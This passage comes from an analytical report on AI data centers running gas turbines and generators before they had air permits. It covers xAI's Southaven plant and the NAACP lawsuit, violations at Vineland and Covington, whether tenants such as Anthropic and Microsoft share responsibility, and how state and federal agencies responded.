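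Earthjustice described the rule as confirming that large turbines like xAI's require construction and air permits, but the quoted passages establish only what kind of source a portable turbine is. Whether a stationary source needs a particular permit still depends on its emissions and the state's rules. Earthjustice's conclusion probably holds at Southaven, because the NAACP's emissions estimate is so far above the threshold.

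After the rule came out, MDEQ kept its position and told Floodlight's reporters that the units were exempt under state rules. This answer has some logic, because EPA had issued emission standards without amending Mississippi's list of exemptions, which still left "mobile source" undefined. EPA's view of its own categories did not settle the matter if MDEQ was free to decide what the term meant. But if the term had its federal meaning, the exemption had never covered the turbines, and the January rule only made that clearer.

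In May 2026, EPA proposed allowing some groundwork before a permit is issued. This would weaken one of the NAACP's arguments, that xAI's concrete pads and utility lines show it had begun construction. Even under the proposed rule, though, the turbines themselves would have had to wait for a permit.

EPA's leadership has also taken xAI's side in court. In July, the Justice Department said that EPA administrator Lee Zeldin supported the department's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). His support does not amend the published rule, but it suggests that EPA did not intend to enforce the rule against xAI.

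### What Judge Brown decided

A judge rules on a motion to dismiss before the parties have presented their evidence. The judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether the law would then give it a case. Judge Brown ruled that it would, on every point xAI had raised. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her one-sentence summary of her holdings.

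She first held that the NAACP has statutory standing, meaning that the Clean Air Act lets plaintiffs like these sue over violations of this kind. Plaintiffs in federal court must also show that the defendant's conduct injured them and that a ruling could help. For this, the NAACP relies on members who live near the plant, two of them less than a mile away, and who say they spend less time outdoors or worry about existing illnesses. Allegations are usually enough at this stage, but the NAACP will need evidence at trial.

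The judge's ruling on mobile sources matters most for the permit question. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she applied the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts and found that the plant is not a mobile source under them. Under that ruling, MDEQ cannot give the term its own meaning. The summary does not mention "temporary" as a separate ground. That ground seems weak, because the state's list contains no exemption based on time and the twelve-month limit matters only for engines that could otherwise be nonroad engines.

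xAI had also argued that it relied on the state's view. The judge accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its position, Stan writes, but said that the court was not bound by it. The letter therefore cannot make the turbines lawful. It may still help xAI later, because the Clean Air Act tells judges to consider a violator's good-faith efforts to comply when they set a penalty. xAI would have a better claim to good faith for the turbines it installed in August 2025 than for those it added the following spring.

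In the last part of its motion, xAI argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional. Article II gives the executive power to the president, and xAI argued that a private group enforcing federal law exercises that power without answering to him. It also invoked the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties. If the court had agreed, the effects would have reached well beyond Southaven, because people use similar citizen-suit provisions to enforce other environmental laws.

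Judge Brown rejected both arguments. She reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name, on their own behalf, and for penalties "that redress harm to themselves." The penalties go to the US Treasury, but the Supreme Court held in 2000, in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, that a penalty can help a polluter's neighbors by deterring further violations.

### What is still undecided

The NAACP must still prove its facts, including how much the plant could emit and what xAI built before it had a permit. If it does, the judge will decide what xAI must do and whether to impose a penalty. She can also revise her October ruling before the case ends. xAI would normally have to wait for a final judgment before appealing, unless the courts allow an earlier appeal. A separate appeal, over how the judge handled the US government's request to join the case, reached the Fifth Circuit in October,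 according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Southaven violation is therefore still disputed, although a court has rejected xAI's main defense.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the NAACP's May request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. On 22 November, Earthjustice's timeline of the case showed no decision. xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP filed the request.

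To get the injunction, the NAACP must show that it will probably win, that its members would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that both the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an order. The October ruling should help it show that it will probably win. As evidence of harm, the NAACP cites a study of the permanent plant in which xAI's own consultants predicted pollution above the "significant impact levels" used in permitting as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks. That plant would emit less than a quarter of the NOx that the NAACP attributes to the temporary one. Exceeding the significant impact levels normally prompts a closer look from regulators and doesn't by itself mean that the air is unsafe. The NAACP's health expert argues that any increase in exposure raises the risk of illness.

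### What xAI could have believed at each stage

In the summer of 2025, xAI had a weak legal argument that its turbines did not need a permit. Federal definitions already suggested that they did, and the company knew from its experience in Memphis that opponents would contest the exemption. Still, the responsible agency had told xAI in writing that it could go ahead, and many companies would have done so.

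That excuse weakened in January 2026, when EPA clearly stated its view of portable turbines, and again on 13 February, when the NAACP gave formal notice of its intent to sue. xAI went on to install another 42 turbines, though it could have stopped at 27 while it waited for the permanent plant, or asked MDEQ to reconsider the exemption in light of the new rule. MDEQ still called the turbines exempt, so xAI was not defying its state regulator, but by then it was relying on the state's tolerance at least as much as on the law.

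The table shows what xAI could expect regulators to do separately from what it could believe about the law. The turbine counts come from the inventory in the July 2026 agreed order. xAI has not published its internal legal advice, so the last column is an inference from the events listed beside it.

| Expansion | What had happened by then | What xAI could reasonably have believed |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025: from 3 turbines to 18 | MDEQ had called the turbines exempt on 29 July. EPA's older standards already treated turbines on trailers as stationary. | MDEQ would not object, and the exemption might well be valid. Opponents would dispute it. |
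| December 2025: 27 | MDEQ had received details of the turbines from xAI's consultants and had not withdrawn the exemption. | Much the same, but with more at stake if the exemption failed, because the plant was now much larger than the first three turbines. |
| By 25 March 2026: 33 | EPA had published its rule on 15 January, and the NAACP had given notice on 13 February. | MDEQ would still not object. xAI could no longer assume that EPA regarded its turbines as nonroad engines. |
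| By 6 May 2026: 54 | The NAACP had sued on 14 April. | It had a defense to argue in court, and a real chance of losing. |
| By 30 July 2026: 69 | The NAACP had asked for an injunction on 6 May. In June the Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the case. | Neither the state nor the federal government was likely to shut the plant down. The argument that the turbines were mobile was no stronger than before. |

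## Which other AI sites lacked permits, and who answers for them?

xAI is not the only company to put gas-fired power at a data center before it had an air permit. In 2026 regulators found violations at two sites unconnected to xAI, in Vineland, New Jersey, and Covington, Georgia. The companies there do not appear to have had anything like the letter in which MDEQ called xAI's turbines exempt. At both sites, several companies share roles that xAI fills by itself in Southaven, so it is harder to say whose conduct the violation reflects.

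### Vineland: 62 generators and a $1.07 million fine

DataOne is building a 300-megawatt data center in Vineland, about 40 miles from Philadelphia. Its customer is Nebius, a Dutch AI computing provider that will serve Microsoft from the site under a $17 billion deal. DataOne planned to generate most of its own electricity. According to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*, the company first asked the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection to permit more than 30 gas engines of a kind common on cruise ships. The department found several deficiencies in the application, and DataOne withdrew it in May 2026. It now plans to use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Until those are ready, the site relies on gas generators the size of tractor-trailers.

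*REVEALED*, Simon's (2026) article for Floodlight, takes the generators' history from a letter DataOne later sent to the department. The first ones arrived in July 2025, shortly before xAI's first turbines reached Southaven. Sixteen started running in October and another 16 in early February, and all 62 had run by June. By the time inspectors noticed them on 29 July, they had run for more than 46,000 hours in total, equivalent to running all 62 nonstop for about a month.

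The department also inspected the site in December 2025 and saw no generators, although DataOne said 16 had been running since October. It declined to comment to Simon on the discrepancy. Neighbors had been complaining about noise, and the county health department had received more than 100 complaints since March, many naming generators as the suspected source. The public learned of the generators in August, when Floodlight flew a thermal camera alongside the site and counted at least 45 running. The department that had inspected the site then confirmed that it had issued no permits for them and had no applications under review.

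The law is simpler in New Jersey than in Southaven. New Jersey requires a preconstruction permit and an operating certificate for any generator of 37 kilowatts or more, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) puts the combined capacity at nearly 123 megawatts, or about 2 megawatts per generator. That is more than fifty times the threshold, so DataOne would have needed permits even if the state had counted each generator separately.

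Counting the generators together can subject them to the stricter review of major sources, which in New Jersey starts at 25 tons of NOx a year. Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement chief, and Xiaomeng Jin, an environmental scientist at Rutgers University, told Simon that the generators could emit more than 1,500 tons a year at full use. At that rate, two generators together would exceed the threshold. Jin estimated that the generators had emitted about 140 tons. If they emitted 140 tons in 46,000 hours, all 62 running for a full year would emit roughly 1,650 tons, so the two estimates are consistent. Both are based on technical data about the equipment rather than measurements of the exhaust.

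On 22 September the department fined DataOne $1.07 million, about $17,000 per generator, and ordered it to obtain permits or stop running the generators. It gave the company 45 days and let it run them in the meantime (Simon, 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*). Major-source review often takes a year or more, so a permit within 45 days was unlikely. The deadline passed around 6 November, and neither the department nor DataOne appears to have announced whether the generators stopped.

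DataOne said that it disagreed with the "temporary generator determination" but would apply for the permits. The phrase suggests that DataOne, like xAI, argues that equipment on site for a short time is exempt. Even a twelve-month exemption like the one MDEQ applied would have expired by then for any generator on site since July 2025. The regulator has found a violation at Vineland, but the company can still contest it by asking for an administrative hearing, according to Hayes (2026), in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*.

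In August, the city of Vineland also issued DataOne two stop-construction orders over the fuel cells and a liquefied natural gas tank, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. Officials wrote that DataOne had done the work without a construction permit and threatened penalties of $2,000 per violation per day if the company did not comply. DataOne replied that it had only been placing equipment under an approved site plan. This is another regulator's finding that the company disputes, but it concerns building rules rather than air pollution. The city has since approved a site plan for the fuel cells and the tank, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*.

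The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group, claims more broadly that construction began in early 2025 without final state permits. This remains an allegation because the September fine concerned only the generators.

### Covington: a stop order, then a permit

Serverfarm, a California company, is building a data center in Covington, about 40 miles east of Atlanta. Next door, the Houston firm VoltaGrid is building a 90-megawatt plant with 33 gas engines to power the data center. Serverfarm also planned 36 or 37 emergency diesel generators (accounts differ). Both companies applied for air permits well in advance. Serverfarm signed its application in September 2025 and VoltaGrid in November, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petition for Expedited Declaratory Judgment and Enforcement Against VoltaGrid* (2026).

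The Georgia Environmental Protection Division issued a draft permit for the plant in March 2026. It was still working on the final version in June, when a resident driving past saw six engines already installed. Inside Climate News' *Georgia’s First ‘Pop-Up’ Power Plant for Data Centers Faces Scrutiny* traces the case to that sighting. In late June, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Request for Enforcement Action* (2026) asked the state to stop both companies, alleging that Serverfarm had also installed its diesel engines without a permit.

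The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported on 1 July that VoltaGrid still had no final permit and that Serverfarm had received the final permit for its backup generators only that week. The state sent both companies notices of violation the next day, according to a later story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). In the notice to VoltaGrid, which SELC attached to its petition, the state told the company to stop building anything that would pollute the air until it had a permit.

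Both companies told regulators that they had misunderstood the rule and thought they could assemble the generators as long as they did not connect them to fuel or power systems, according to WSB-TV's *Data center, “pop-up” power plant fined just $41,500 after starting without permit* (2026). VoltaGrid has experience in this business. It advertises "temporary bridge power" to data centers, and its senior director for health, safety and environment signed the permit application. The rule could still confuse a newcomer, because a builder may store machines on a site while it waits for a permit.

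Swartz (2026), in *State fines companies for ‘pop-up’ power plants for data center*, reported that VoltaGrid agreed to pay $11,500 and Serverfarm $31,000 under consent orders published on 30 September. The fines total $42,500, but WSB-TV lists the same two amounts and gives the total as $41,500.

State law allows fines of up to $25,000 a day, so VoltaGrid paid less than half of one day's maximum. Fines in Georgia are usually modest. The state's largest air pollution fine in an earlier five-year period was $185,000 and the sixth largest was $51,000, according to a list in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. It is less clear why Serverfarm, whose diesel generators are for emergencies, paid more than VoltaGrid, whose engines would run around the clock. An SELC lawyer contrasted the fines with New Jersey's penalty of more than $1 million against DataOne, but DataOne had run its generators for months,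 while the Georgia notices concerned construction.

In Covington, a regulator found a violation and the companies have settled. They said they misunderstood the rule, which comes close to admitting that they broke it. They have since received a permit with stricter terms than the draft. VoltaGrid may run no more than 30 of its 33 engines at once, and the SELC lawyer estimates that the changes cut emissions by about 20 percent compared with the original proposal. Maurice Carter, who leads the local group Sustainable Newton, thought the fines were too small to deter anyone but called the permit a win.

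The stop order also came early enough for the state to change the permit before the plant was supplying a working data center. New Jersey found its 62 generators when the site already depended on them. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta data center didn’t have permits to start construction* (2026) reports that Georgia acted after a tip. Without that tip from a passing resident, the first inspection might have found a finished plant.

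### Builders that applied first

Some data center builders seek approval at the start, although their cases get less attention. In January 2026, Pennsylvania approved 176 backup diesel generators for an AI data center in Lancaster after taking public comments in November, according to PA Environment Daily's *DEP Issues Air Quality Permit For 176* (2026). Northern Data applied in March 2025 for 37 emergency generators at a proposed site in Maysville, Georgia, about as many as Serverfarm wanted in the same state. According to Georgia EPD's review, Northern Data offered to cap its NOx at 24 tons a year to keep its benzene emissions below a state threshold.

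An early application does not prove that a builder waited for the permit. Serverfarm and VoltaGrid also applied months before anyone saw engines on their site. Waiting is easier with backup generators, because they run for few hours and a data center can open on grid power alone. A better comparison for Southaven or Vineland would be a developer that needed a gas plant to open and still waited for the permit before installing it.

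Developers who apply before building can also be refused. Starwood Digital Ventures sought approval for a data center with 516 generators in Delaware City, and the state turned it down under a law that restricts industry along the coast. The company appealed to a state board, which held three days of hearings in March 2026 and then issued its *Decision and Final Order*. News From The States reports that the board upheld the refusal. The main question was whether a data center counts as heavy industry, which is a land-use issue, unlike the air permits at issue in Vineland. A former law school institute director expected further appeals to take between 18 months and three years. Starwood had no running plant to shut down, so refusing was easier for the state than it would have been in Vineland.

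These cases cannot give a violation rate, partly because of how people found them. SELC's aerial photographs, Floodlight's thermal cameras and a resident driving to town revealed the violations or alleged violations, and New Jersey's inspectors missed theirs on the first visit. A remote site with no organized opponents or interested newsroom could run unpermitted generators for a long time without anyone reporting it. But reporters and campaigners go where neighbors are already complaining, so the sites they examine are probably worse than average. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

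Dividing the known violations by Cleanview's count of 59 US data centers would not give a meaningful violation rate, because the count covers plans to generate power, many of which will go through permitting in the ordinary way. A usable rate would need a random sample of sites that already have on-site generation, with the date each generator arrived and the date its permit was issued. Satellite images and state permit files could supply most of that.

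Vineland and Covington show that companies other than xAI and Elon Musk's other businesses also start before the permit arrives, and that this happens in states whose regulators object. These cases do not show that Amazon, Google, Meta or OpenAI and their builders have clean records, or that the practice is confined to the United States. That a company does not appear in a handful of cases found in this way is very weak evidence that it obtained its permits on time.

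xAI still stands out for scale. Its temporary turbines in Southaven reached about 1,775 megawatts, more than fourteen times the capacity of DataOne's generators. On the law, DataOne seems to have had the weaker excuse, since its regulator never told it to go ahead, as far as anyone has reported.

### Several companies at one site

The duty to hold a permit normally falls on the operator. In Southaven that is xAI's own subsidiary, but elsewhere the roles are divided.

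| Site | Data center builder or owner | Company responsible for the power equipment | Known tenants | Who faced enforcement or legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vineland | DataOne, for Nebius | DataOne | Microsoft, through Nebius | DataOne |
| Covington | Serverfarm | VoltaGrid (gas engines), Serverfarm (diesel generators) | None named in press coverage of the fines | Both companies |
| Colossus 1 | xAI | xAI | Anthropic, from mid-2026 | xAI, which the NAACP threatened to sue |
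| Colossus 2, with power from Southaven | xAI | MZX Tech, xAI's subsidiary | Anthropic, for some of the capacity | xAI and MZX Tech, which the NAACP sued |

Dividing a site between companies can change how strict its permit is. Regulators normally count neighboring equipment together when it is under common control, so two separate companies may each stay below a threshold they would cross together. In Covington, VoltaGrid told the state that neither company would control the other's daily operations, and Serverfarm wrote much the same. On that basis, Georgia's draft permit treated the gas engines as a separate, minor source. Sustainable Newton objected, and the final permit has stricter limits because it treats the power plant and the data center as one source.

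The companies' statements have also caused them trouble under Georgia's electricity law, which assigns customers to particular suppliers. The Covington site was already a Georgia Power customer or about to become one. SELC's petition, filed for Sustainable Newton and four residents, argues that if VoltaGrid is a separate company, its sale of power to Serverfarm is a retail sale it has no right to make. A company may generate electricity for its own use, so calling the two businesses one would have helped them against this argument, but it would have weakened their position on the air permit.

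The residents' position has a similar tension, because Sustainable Newton welcomed a permit that treats the two companies as one source. Both positions could be right, since one law covers the control of emissions and the other covers the sale of power. In October the Georgia Public Service Commission was still considering whether VoltaGrid's plan breaks state law, so that part of the case remains in dispute.

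The petition also quotes a Serverfarm representative who told the city council in December 2024 that the gas engines supplying "temporary" power would run for several years, until a substation was ready.

### What Microsoft said about Vineland

The Vineland site's known link to Microsoft is the supply contract with Nebius, though some press reports call the site "Microsoft-backed." When Floodlight exposed the generators in August, Microsoft declined to comment and Nebius did not respond. After the fine, a Microsoft spokesperson told Simon that the company expects suppliers to "meet all applicable legal and regulatory obligations" and that it was working with DataOne on the move to permanent power.

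The first part of the statement puts the duty on the supplier, as the law does. The second part makes it harder to argue that Microsoft was too far removed to act. If Microsoft can work directly with DataOne on fuel cells, it could presumably have asked to see DataOne's air permits. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft did so, or whether it knew about the generators before August. It had some reason to ask, because DataOne had withdrawn its engine application in May, months before the new site was due to open, and must have been getting power somehow.

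A customer's deadline can also contribute to the violation. Ben Raabe, who runs a contracting firm and has no reported connection to the project, told WHYY that data centers have tighter construction schedules than any other kind of building because tenants' leases fix an opening date. He said some early work is legitimate, but some builders are gambling that the rest of their permits will come through "before anyone notices the gap." The terms of the Vineland deal are not public, so it is unknown how much a late opening would have cost DataOne or Nebius.

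### Anthropic's lease of Colossus

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would "use all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, according to *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (Wittenberg, 2026). The reported price is $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. In the quoted part of the announcement, Anthropic does not say whether it asked xAI about its permits or set any conditions.

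Criticism came quickly, some of it from people who usually defend data centers. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) called the choice of site "a really bad look," though he accepted that Anthropic was severely short of computing power. He quoted Andy Masley, a writer known for rebutting exaggerated claims about data centers' water and land use, who said, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center."

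Much of this criticism was about what xAI had done at Colossus 1 before Anthropic arrived. By the NAACP's own account, that site had been running on permitted turbines and grid power since the summer of 2025. Canceling Anthropic's lease would therefore not have removed any unpermitted turbines from South Memphis, though one could still object to Anthropic paying large sums to a company with a bad record there.

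Anthropic faces a harder question over Colossus 2, where it had also booked capacity, as Willison noted in an 11 June update. Colossus 2 gets power from Southaven, where the temporary turbines were running and the NAACP had sued in April. On the day Anthropic announced the first deal, the NAACP asked the court to shut down 33 of those turbines. EPA had published its view of portable turbines in January. Anyone checking the site before signing could have found all of this in a few hours, but a tenant would have had to ask for the true number of turbines, which was already twice xAI's last public figure.

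The two data centers may also be linked because xAI has to do its own work elsewhere if Anthropic takes over Colossus 1, and Colossus 2 runs on Southaven power. Musk said xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 before he agreed to the lease, which suggests that Anthropic did not cause the move, though the lease made it harder to reverse. xAI added 15 turbines in Southaven between 6 May and the end of July, but it is not publicly known whether any of them served Anthropic's capacity. According to Willison, Google also bought computing capacity from xAI, so the same questions apply to Google if that capacity is at Colossus 2.

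### Should a tenant answer for its landlord's permits?

The legal case against a tenant is weak. The Clean Air Act's section on standards for new sources defines an owner or operator as anyone who "owns, leases, operates, controls, or supervises" the source. A company that buys computing time does not do any of these things to a power plant, in the ordinary sense of the words. The case might be stronger against a tenant that leased a whole building at a site like Covington, where the regulator treats the data center and its power plant as one source. No regulator or plaintiff in these cases has tried that argument, which would be a new use of the definition.

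Permit violations at a site can still count against a tenant when judging its conduct. The tenant pays for the site, its opening date sets the schedule, and it can refuse to sign the lease. If only the operator is held responsible, a developer could keep its record clean by renting from companies that break the rules on its behalf. Permit violations would also be a poor way to compare developers, since xAI would look worse than its tenants partly because it owns its turbines.

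The main objection is that a tenant has to judge a legal question that the authorities have not settled. To disregard MDEQ's letter to xAI, Anthropic would have to read air pollution law more strictly than the state agency in charge. This objection has some force for a tenant that signed in the autumn of 2025, but less for one that signed in May or June 2026, when EPA had contradicted the theory behind the exemption and a lawsuit was pending. A tenant can also stay away from a site until a court rules, without deciding for itself who is right.

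A second objection is that refusing would have achieved little, because computing power is scarce and xAI could have found another customer or used the machines itself. A refusal probably would not have stopped the turbines, but that matters much less for what the decision reveals about the tenant than for how much good a refusal would have done. A developer that badly needs computing power gives up something valuable if it refuses a site because of its permits. If it accepts, it shows only that its need outweighed its concern about the permits, which is unsurprising and could be true of a company that takes AI safety rules very seriously.

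The public evidence for holding a tenant partly responsible is strongest for Anthropic's booking at Colossus 2, because the dispute was public and the turbines were still running. It is weaker for Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1. Microsoft's responsibility is unclear, because nobody outside the companies knows what it had learned about Vineland's generators before August. This ranking could change if the contracts became public, because any of these tenants may have demanded permits or pollution controls.

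Such terms would not be unusual. A tenant could ask for copies of every air permit before signing, require the landlord to pass on any notice from a regulator, and refuse to pay for capacity that depends on unpermitted generators. Musk claims a comparable power for the landlord. He wrote after the Anthropic deal that xAI reserves the right to "reclaim the compute" if a tenant's AI harms humanity, although it isn't clear that the contract includes this right. A permit clause would also have to allow a later opening date while an application is pending. Otherwise the landlord would still lose money for every month it waited, and would have the same reason to start the generators early.

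## How have governments responded?

No government body with authority over xAI's turbines in Memphis or Southaven appears to have ordered the company to turn them off. Local and state regulators mostly gave permission or set terms for turbine projects that were already under way. The federal government went to court to protect the turbines. Judge Brown has ruled against xAI but has not yet decided whether to stop the turbines.

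| Body | Main decisions | Stopped, regularized or defended? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby County Health Department | Took the view that temporary turbines needed no permit; permitted 15 turbines in July 2025 | Regularized |
| MDEQ | Exempted temporary turbines in July 2025; agreed on retirement dates in July 2026 | Defended the exemption and regularized the fleet |
| EPA | Published its view of portable turbines in January 2026; took no known enforcement action; backed dismissal of the NAACP's suit in July | Left alone, then defended |
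| Justice Department | Asked a court in June 2026 to end the NAACP's suit | Defended |

### Shelby County: a permit for some of the turbines

The county health department held that the temporary turbines at Colossus 1 needed no permit, as xAI's consultant also argued. SELC first complained in August 2024, but the department did not issue a permit at the site until July 2025, after the NAACP had threatened to sue. With the permit, the department published a "Nonroad Engine Decision," whose title suggests that the county still accepted the theory behind the exemption.

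The permit probably reduced pollution, because xAI had planned to start using SCR only once it had a permit. The county's effect on the other turbines is less clear. An SELC attorney told Scientific American that they disappeared from Memphis around the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi. If xAI moved some of them, part of the pollution moved a few miles south, where the county had no authority and the state regulator had just accepted the same argument.

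### Mississippi: the agreed order

MDEQ attached conditions to its exemption from the start. In its July 2025 letter, it asked xAI to use any extra controls available for portable turbines to limit nitrogen oxides and fine particles. It also called the exemption "contingent" on the turbines staying mobile and temporary, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The agency later said it would evaluate enforcement if a turbine stayed longer.

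The first three turbines were due to reach the twelve-month limit on 1 August 2026. MZX Tech, xAI's subsidiary, had asked for more time because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. On 30 July MDEQ signed the agreed order with the company, which allows 13 turbines to run past the limit until 31 December. This gives five more months to the first three turbines and about a month or less to the six that arrived last.

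MDEQ chose these 13 because they all have SCR and it considered them able to meet the emission limits in the permanent plant's permit, although it based this on the manufacturer's specifications. They also make up only about 214 of the fleet's 1,775 megawatts. In return for the exemption, MZX Tech must keep each turbine's pollution controls running, which partly answers the NAACP's complaint that xAI could switch off voluntary equipment whenever it liked. The company must also report every two weeks which turbines it has shut down, and continuously monitor temperature and pressure on the turbines with SCR. If it breaks a condition for any turbine, that turbine immediately loses its exemption and needs a permit. Because a permit takes months, the turbine would in practice have to shut down.

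The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality, acting through MDEQ, imposed no fine. It agreed with xAI that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements." The order is therefore closer to a finding of compliance than to a finding of violation, and xAI soon used it in court. According to Bot Mutiny, the company cited the retirement schedule in an October brief as evidence that the turbines were "truly temporary" and said that "nearly a dozen" were already gone. That matches the 11 due to retire in August.

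The dates in the order mostly follow the company's own plans. MZX Tech proposed the retirement schedule, under which each of the 55 turbines without SCR must stop a day before the anniversary of its arrival. This adds nothing to MDEQ's existing twelve-month limit. The order also bars new temporary turbines after 15 July, two weeks before it was signed, but the ban did not remove any turbines. Nine had arrived in the week ending that day, the last two on 15 July. xAI may have hurried its final deliveries to beat a date already under discussion, or MDEQ may have picked the date to fit the deliveries.

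The turbines that may stay longest also have weaker controls. From January 2027, the remaining fleet will be 42 turbines without selective catalytic reduction, and none of them has to stop before 23 March. By the order's inventory, their combined capacity is 1,200 megawatts, about the same as the whole permanent plant. In Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*, opponents said that the order would allow another year of "illegal air pollution." The order does allow the turbines to run for another year, but no court has yet ruled that the pollution is illegal.

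The order also makes the exemption look more like a favor than a legal definition. Whether a turbine is a mobile source would normally depend on the turbine, but under the order it also depends on whether MZX Tech files its reports on time. MDEQ wrote that it was "exercising its discretion" to let the 13 turbines continue to count as mobile sources. An agency with that much discretion can in effect issue a permit without holding a hearing or setting emission limits. In October, Judge Brown ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. Her ruling undercuts this approach, although she was deciding xAI's motion to dismiss, not reviewing the order.

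The permit for the permanent plant went to a public hearing. More than 300 people came, and every speaker opposed the permit. According to local news reports summarized by Scientific American, no one from the permit board attended and no one from xAI spoke. The board approved the permit anyway. Opposition alone is not a legal reason to refuse a permit, but the hearing gave residents a record they could use in an appeal. They had no hearing for the temporary turbines, which were already running.

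MDEQ can enforce rules against xAI, since it sent the stormwater notices only eleven days after signing the order. But the agency could not have found a violation at the turbine plant without admitting that its own letter was wrong.

### EPA: a rule without enforcement

EPA did not have to accept Mississippi's view. It can order a company to comply, and it can block the construction of a large source that lacks a proper permit. In a 2004 case from Alaska, the Supreme Court upheld EPA's power to block a project that a state agency had approved. EPA explained in January 2026 that portable turbines can be stationary sources, but it does not appear to have used either power in Southaven since then.

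The EPA hasn't publicly explained in detail why it didn't take action against xAI's Southaven site. One likely influence is a December 2025 memo in which the head of its enforcement office wrote that enforcement "must properly consider Executive Orders." President Trump had signed orders calling for rapid growth in energy supply and for American dominance in AI. The White House also encouraged companies to supply their own electricity. In March 2026 it introduced a voluntary pledge, which xAI signed, to "build, bring, or buy" the power their data centers need. The pledge doesn't waive any permit, but enforcement against Southaven would have targeted a site that did roughly what the White House had asked for.

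In April, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees EPA, wrote to the agency about xAI. He quoted the xAI manager who had described Southaven as a copy of the Memphis project. A minority senator can question an agency but has little power to make it answer or act.

### The Justice Department's case for ending the suit

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) asked Judge Brown on 15 June to let the United States join the case against xAI as a plaintiff and then to dismiss the case permanently. It sought to join as a plaintiff because federal court rules let a plaintiff drop a lawsuit without the judge's approval if the defendant has not yet filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment, and xAI had filed neither.

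The department argued that because the Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit "as a matter of right," the government has the same status as an original party when it joins, including the power to dismiss. It also argued that the government is the Act's main enforcer, with citizens in a supporting role, so its decision that a case should not go ahead should prevail over theirs. Finally, the department raised an Article II objection like xAI's. It said the law might be unconstitutional if citizens could seek penalties against the president's wishes, and the court should choose the reading that avoids this problem.

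The department's argument is weakest where it moves from joining a case to ending it. A plaintiff can normally drop only its own claims, not those of another plaintiff who wants to continue. The department cited the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, as a law that keeps the executive in control. But that law expressly lets the government dismiss such suits, and the Clean Air Act has no similar provision. The government can block many citizen suits by bringing its own case first, but the department objected that relying on this option would force the executive to prosecute a company it had decided to leave alone.

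Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises businesses, raised another difficulty. Its *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* distinguishes between declining to punish a violation and deciding that a company has no duty to comply. Enforcement discretion ordinarily means the first. In Southaven, neither EPA nor the state had required xAI to seek a preconstruction permit for the temporary turbines, so the Justice Department was claiming discretion over a duty that no regulator had acknowledged. That power is much broader, because an agency could remove a legal requirement for one company by never applying it.

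The department did not argue that the turbines were lawful. It reported MDEQ's view and referred to a violation "assuming any occurred." Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s xAI* describes this as a failure to dispute that the pollution is unlawful. That is accurate, but the department's silence is not an admission, since it had no need to address the question if it could end the case without doing so.

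### The national security argument

The department said it wanted the case to end because the military uses Grok. In an attached declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, wrote that Grok is one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work and one of three suited to critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. He said Grok helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran, and that a shortage of power or computing capacity would severely affect many of the tools military staff use. The department also cited a presidential memorandum from earlier that month, which warned against depending on a single AI vendor.

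If those statements are true, the government has an interest in keeping Grok running. The motion does not show how much of the Southaven plant that requires. The department gave no figure for the electricity or computing power that military work uses. xAI wrote in its October brief that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so an injunction would also interrupt ordinary commercial business. xAI could presumably give military work priority if it had to cut back, unless its contracts prevent this.

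xAI told the appeals court that under an injunction Grok "would effectively cease to function", and that the order would cost the company billions of dollars. It also disputed that the turbines had harmed local air quality, pointing out that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles.

No court has tested these claims against evidence, and the department did not ask Judge Brown to. It told her that its reasons "do not dictate" whether she should dismiss the case, because in its view she had no say. National security is more relevant to the dispute over the preliminary injunction, where a judge must weigh the public interest. There, for example, she could consider letting some turbines run for military work while others stop. If the department had a right to dismiss the whole suit, she could not order that kind of compromise.

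The Pentagon is also an xAI customer, having awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025. The contract gives Pentagon officials direct knowledge of what Grok does and a reason to protect their access to it.

### How the courts have responded

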